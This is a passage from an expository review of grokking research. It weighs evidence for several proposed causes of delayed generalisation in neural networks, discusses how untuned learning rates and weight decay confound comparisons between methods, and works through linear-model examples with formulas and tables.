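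The best evidence that late feature learning causes the delay comes from an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, who lengthened or removed the delay by changing the scale of a network's outputs, without using weight decay. But late feature learning cannot explain the delay in ridge regression, where the features never change.

The best evidence that logit growth causes the delay is that ⊥Grad, which blocks updates that only scale the outputs, led to generalisation sooner than the best weight decay Prieto and colleagues tried. But the result fits the norm account equally well. Delays with squared-error loss are the hardest to explain by logit growth, because that loss does not reward unlimited scaling.

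The clearest support for the idea that unequal speeds across gradient directions cause the delay comes from Wang, who found that orthogonalisation alone reproduced Muon's whole advantage over AdamW on addition. The strongest evidence against this explanation is that all 20 of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's networks generalised late, even though exact orthogonalisation had equalised the speeds in their hidden layer.

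#### Testing the representation directly

The remaining proposal is that the network's representations start out uninformative and take a long time to improve. Howe tested this by adding a contrastive loss to a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97. This loss pulls together the hidden vectors of training examples in the same group and pushes the others apart. Howe changed only how the examples were grouped:

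- With groups based on the correct answer, a + b, 22 of 30 networks generalised within 50,000 epochs.
- With groups based on a − b, which needs the same waves but combines them differently, 14 of 15 generalised.
- With random groups of the same sizes, none of 20 did.

The random groups show that forcing an unsuitable representation on a network can stop it from generalising. All ten networks without the extra loss generalised, so this result does not show what causes the ordinary delay. Even the correct groups had mixed effects. At the strongest setting, one network generalised in 2,000 epochs instead of 5,500, but two of ten did not generalise.

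The contrastive loss also made the weight norm two to three times larger, which complicated the result. When Howe forced 15 networks without this loss to follow the same enlarged norms, none generalised. Howe also trained ten networks with the correct groups while holding their norm to the path it takes in ordinary training. All ten generalised, with a median speed-up of 6.6 times.

This last comparison is the best evidence for the representation account, because the weight norm changed in the same way during training with and without the contrastive loss. The result that is hardest to explain on this account is that the random 14-digit codes of Prieto and colleagues removed the delay, although they contain no information about the numbers' order or size.

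### What a successful method shows about the cause

A method can shorten the delay by removing its cause, by compensating for it, or by making each training step larger. For example, weight decay and more precise arithmetic can both bring a network out of softmax collapse, but only more precise arithmetic removes the rounding error that causes it. In Wang's experiments, tripling AdamW's learning rate helped more than switching to Muon, but this does not show that a low learning rate is the single cause of the delay.

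Experimenters often give two methods the same learning rate to rule out an effect of step size, but this works only if both methods turn the learning rate into steps of similar length. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) reports a search over learning rates and weight decays for three optimisers on modular addition. The shortest median times to generalise were 650 steps for AdamW, 800 for plain gradient descent and 875 for Muon, although only two of three AdamW runs generalised at its best setting. The best learning rates were 0.003, 0.3 and 0.04 respectively, so a comparison at any single learning rate would have put at least two of the optimisers at a disadvantage.

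AdamW took 2,200 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 2, and Muon would have looked 2.5 times faster against that baseline. Once tuned, plain gradient descent, the slow baseline in Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob's modular arithmetic experiments, was nearly as fast as AdamW. Muon may still be more stable, since it reached stable generalisation sooner than AdamW at the highest learning rate Wang tried.

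Weight decay needs the same tuning, because a method may only be making up for too little of it in the baseline. That is probably the case when the method loses its advantage over a well-tuned baseline. GeomDR, for example, lost most of its speed-up against a baseline with stronger decay. A method that keeps its advantage must be doing something that more decay cannot.

Combining two methods can show whether they act on the same obstacle. Suppose the delay is 10,000 steps and each method alone cuts it to 5,000:

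- If both remove the same obstacle, the combination should still leave about 5,000 steps.
- If each doubles the speed of the same process, it should leave 2,500.
- If they remove different stages of the delay, almost nothing should remain.

This test requires retuning the methods when they are combined. When Howe added Grokfast at its usual gain to the contrastive loss, none of ten networks generalised, but five did at a tenth of that gain. The failure at the usual gain is weak evidence about whether the methods act on the same cause, because the contrastive loss changes the gradient that Grokfast's filter amplifies.

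Howe also combined the contrastive loss with a norm fixed at 45, below the values it usually takes during training, and the median speed-up rose to 8.6 times. Runs at that norm without the contrastive loss would show how much of the speed-up comes from the low norm alone.

### Differences that change with the settings

The same problem affects comparisons between types of network. Manir and Rupa varied depth, architecture, activation function and weight decay on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the pairs for training. Correcting their settings reduced the transformer's delay from 2.18 to 1.11 times that of a feed-forward network. They then searched for the best weight decay for each network and repeated the comparison with five seeds. The delay then averaged 50,800 steps for the transformer and 26,800 for the feed-forward network, a ratio of 1.90.

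The larger ratio is uncertain, although Manir and Rupa treat this as the definitive comparison. The transformer's average delay was 50,800 steps both before and after the search, so the ratio rose only because the feed-forward network improved. In the search, which used three seeds, the chosen weight decay cut the transformer's delay from 44,000 steps to 24,000, but this gain disappeared with five seeds. The transformer's delays varied so much that the remaining gap could be due to chance. The two networks also used different optimisers, AdamW and gradient descent with momentum, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

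The effect of the activation function, which determines how a neuron responds to its input, depended even more on the settings. Manir and Rupa compared ReLU with GELU, a smoother alternative, and tanh, an S-shaped function. The table shows how many four-layer feed-forward networks generalised and the average delay of those that did.

| Activation | Width 256, weight decay 0.002 | Width 512, weight decay 0.0005 |
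|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (45,600 steps) |
| ReLU | 2 of 5 (266,000) | 5 of 5 (196,800) |
| Tanh | 3 of 5 (242,667) | 2 of 5 (188,000) |

GELU was the worst choice in one set-up and the best in the other. The learning rate also differed between the set-ups, so it is hard to say which change was responsible. On multiplication, GELU was again about 3.8 times faster than ReLU, but Manir and Rupa used the weight decay that had worked best with GELU. Tuning weight decay separately for ReLU might reduce the gap.

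The table also weakens Manir and Rupa's conclusion that deeper networks need stabilisation such as skip connections and normalisation. At width 256, four of five two-layer networks generalised but no four-layer GELU network did. Three of five eight-layer networks also generalised, but these were wider and had skip connections and normalisation. In the second set-up, however, all the four-layer GELU networks generalised without such stabilisation.

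They also report that a ReLU network and a GELU network generalised at almost the same weight norm, although the delay was 6.9 times longer with ReLU. However, those two runs used different strengths of weight decay. At the same strength, the delay was 180,000 steps with ReLU and 54,000 with GELU, a ratio of 3.3, with one run each. The two networks had the same initial norm and similar final norms, so the delays should have been almost equal if they depended only on how fast weight decay shrinks the weights. If the gap holds across seeds, the norm alone cannot determine the delay.

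### Similar curves from different delays

In a real network, several possible causes usually change together. Simple models let researchers separate them, and show that a late rise in test accuracy can have very different causes.

Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, study a classifier that predicts the sign of w · x + b. The best boundary between their two classes passes through the origin, so the bias b should be zero. Late in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to that boundary, which are called support vectors. If one class has more of them, training pulls the bias towards about

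½ ln(S₊/S₋),

where S₊ and S₋ are the numbers of support vectors in the two classes. With four in one class for every three in the other, this gives 0.144, and the measured bias was about 0.14.

The boundary's distance from the origin is |b|/‖w‖, where b is the bias and w the weights. Once the bias has settled, the boundary returns to the right place only as the weights grow, which they do logarithmically with time. Accuracy on test points near the boundary fell to chance and recovered only after about a million epochs. The model has fixed features and no weight decay, and in this case weight growth ends the delay instead of causing it. However, accuracy on ordinary test points reached 100% within about 100 epochs, and Vedantam and colleagues note that they did not observe grokking in its usual form.

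Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model whose curves look more like ordinary grokking. Each example has a label y, which is 1 or −1. One core feature equals εy, so it always reveals the label but is faint when ε is small. The other d features, called nuisance features, are random numbers unrelated to the label. The model multiplies the core feature by the product of two weights, u and v, and predicts

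θy + z · w, with θ = εuv.

Here z is the list of nuisance features and w is the list of their weights. Test accuracy is Φ(θ/‖w‖), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. To raise it, the model has to rely more on the core feature and less on the nuisance features.

The nuisance weights quickly fit most of the training labels using chance correlations. The coefficient θ grows slowly because the core feature is faint. As θ grows, it leaves less for the nuisance weights to fit, and they shrink.

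#### A worked case

One of Gning and Dohmatob's experiments uses n = 400 training examples, d = 360 nuisance features, ε = 0.01 and no weight decay. Suppose θ starts at 0.1. The calculation depends on

ρ = (n − d)/n = 0.1,

which sets the basic time scale, 1/(2ερ) = 500. Once the nuisance weights have settled, their norm is about

(1 − θ)√(1/ρ − 1) = 3(1 − θ).

For 95% test accuracy, θ must be 1.645 times this norm, which happens at θ = 0.83. The time at which θ reaches a given value is

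500 ln[9θ/(1 − θ)].

| Time | Core coefficient θ | Nuisance norm | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.10 | 2.70 | 51% |
| 1,100 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 63% |
| 1,900 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 95% |

Training accuracy can reach about 99.96% while θ is still close to 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.5, a time of 1,900 corresponds to about 3,800 steps of gradient descent. The formulas are approximations for large datasets and assume that the nuisance weights adapt immediately, but the measured times agreed well with them.

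Several changes would shorten this delay. According to the same formulas, making the core feature ten times stronger reduces the time from 1,900 to 190, and doubling the number of examples to 800 reduces it to about 240. A stronger core feature makes θ grow faster, while more examples also make the nuisance weights smaller. Success with either change would not show which part of the process had been slow.

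A weight decay of 0.0001 would lengthen the delay to about 2,540. Decay shrinks the core weights as well as the nuisance weights, and when it exceeds about 0.00017, θ never reaches the required 0.83. In the experiment with a decay of 0.001, the model did not reach 95% test accuracy.

The delay can also continue after the model has mostly learned the core feature. With 395 nuisance features instead of 360, the settled nuisance weights are about three times larger at the same θ. A coefficient of 0.83 then gives only about 71% test accuracy.

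In the ridge regression of Xu and colleagues, stronger weight decay shortens the delay, which is the opposite of its effect in Gning and Dohmatob's model. The accuracy curves alone might not distinguish the two models, but training each with several strengths of weight decay would.
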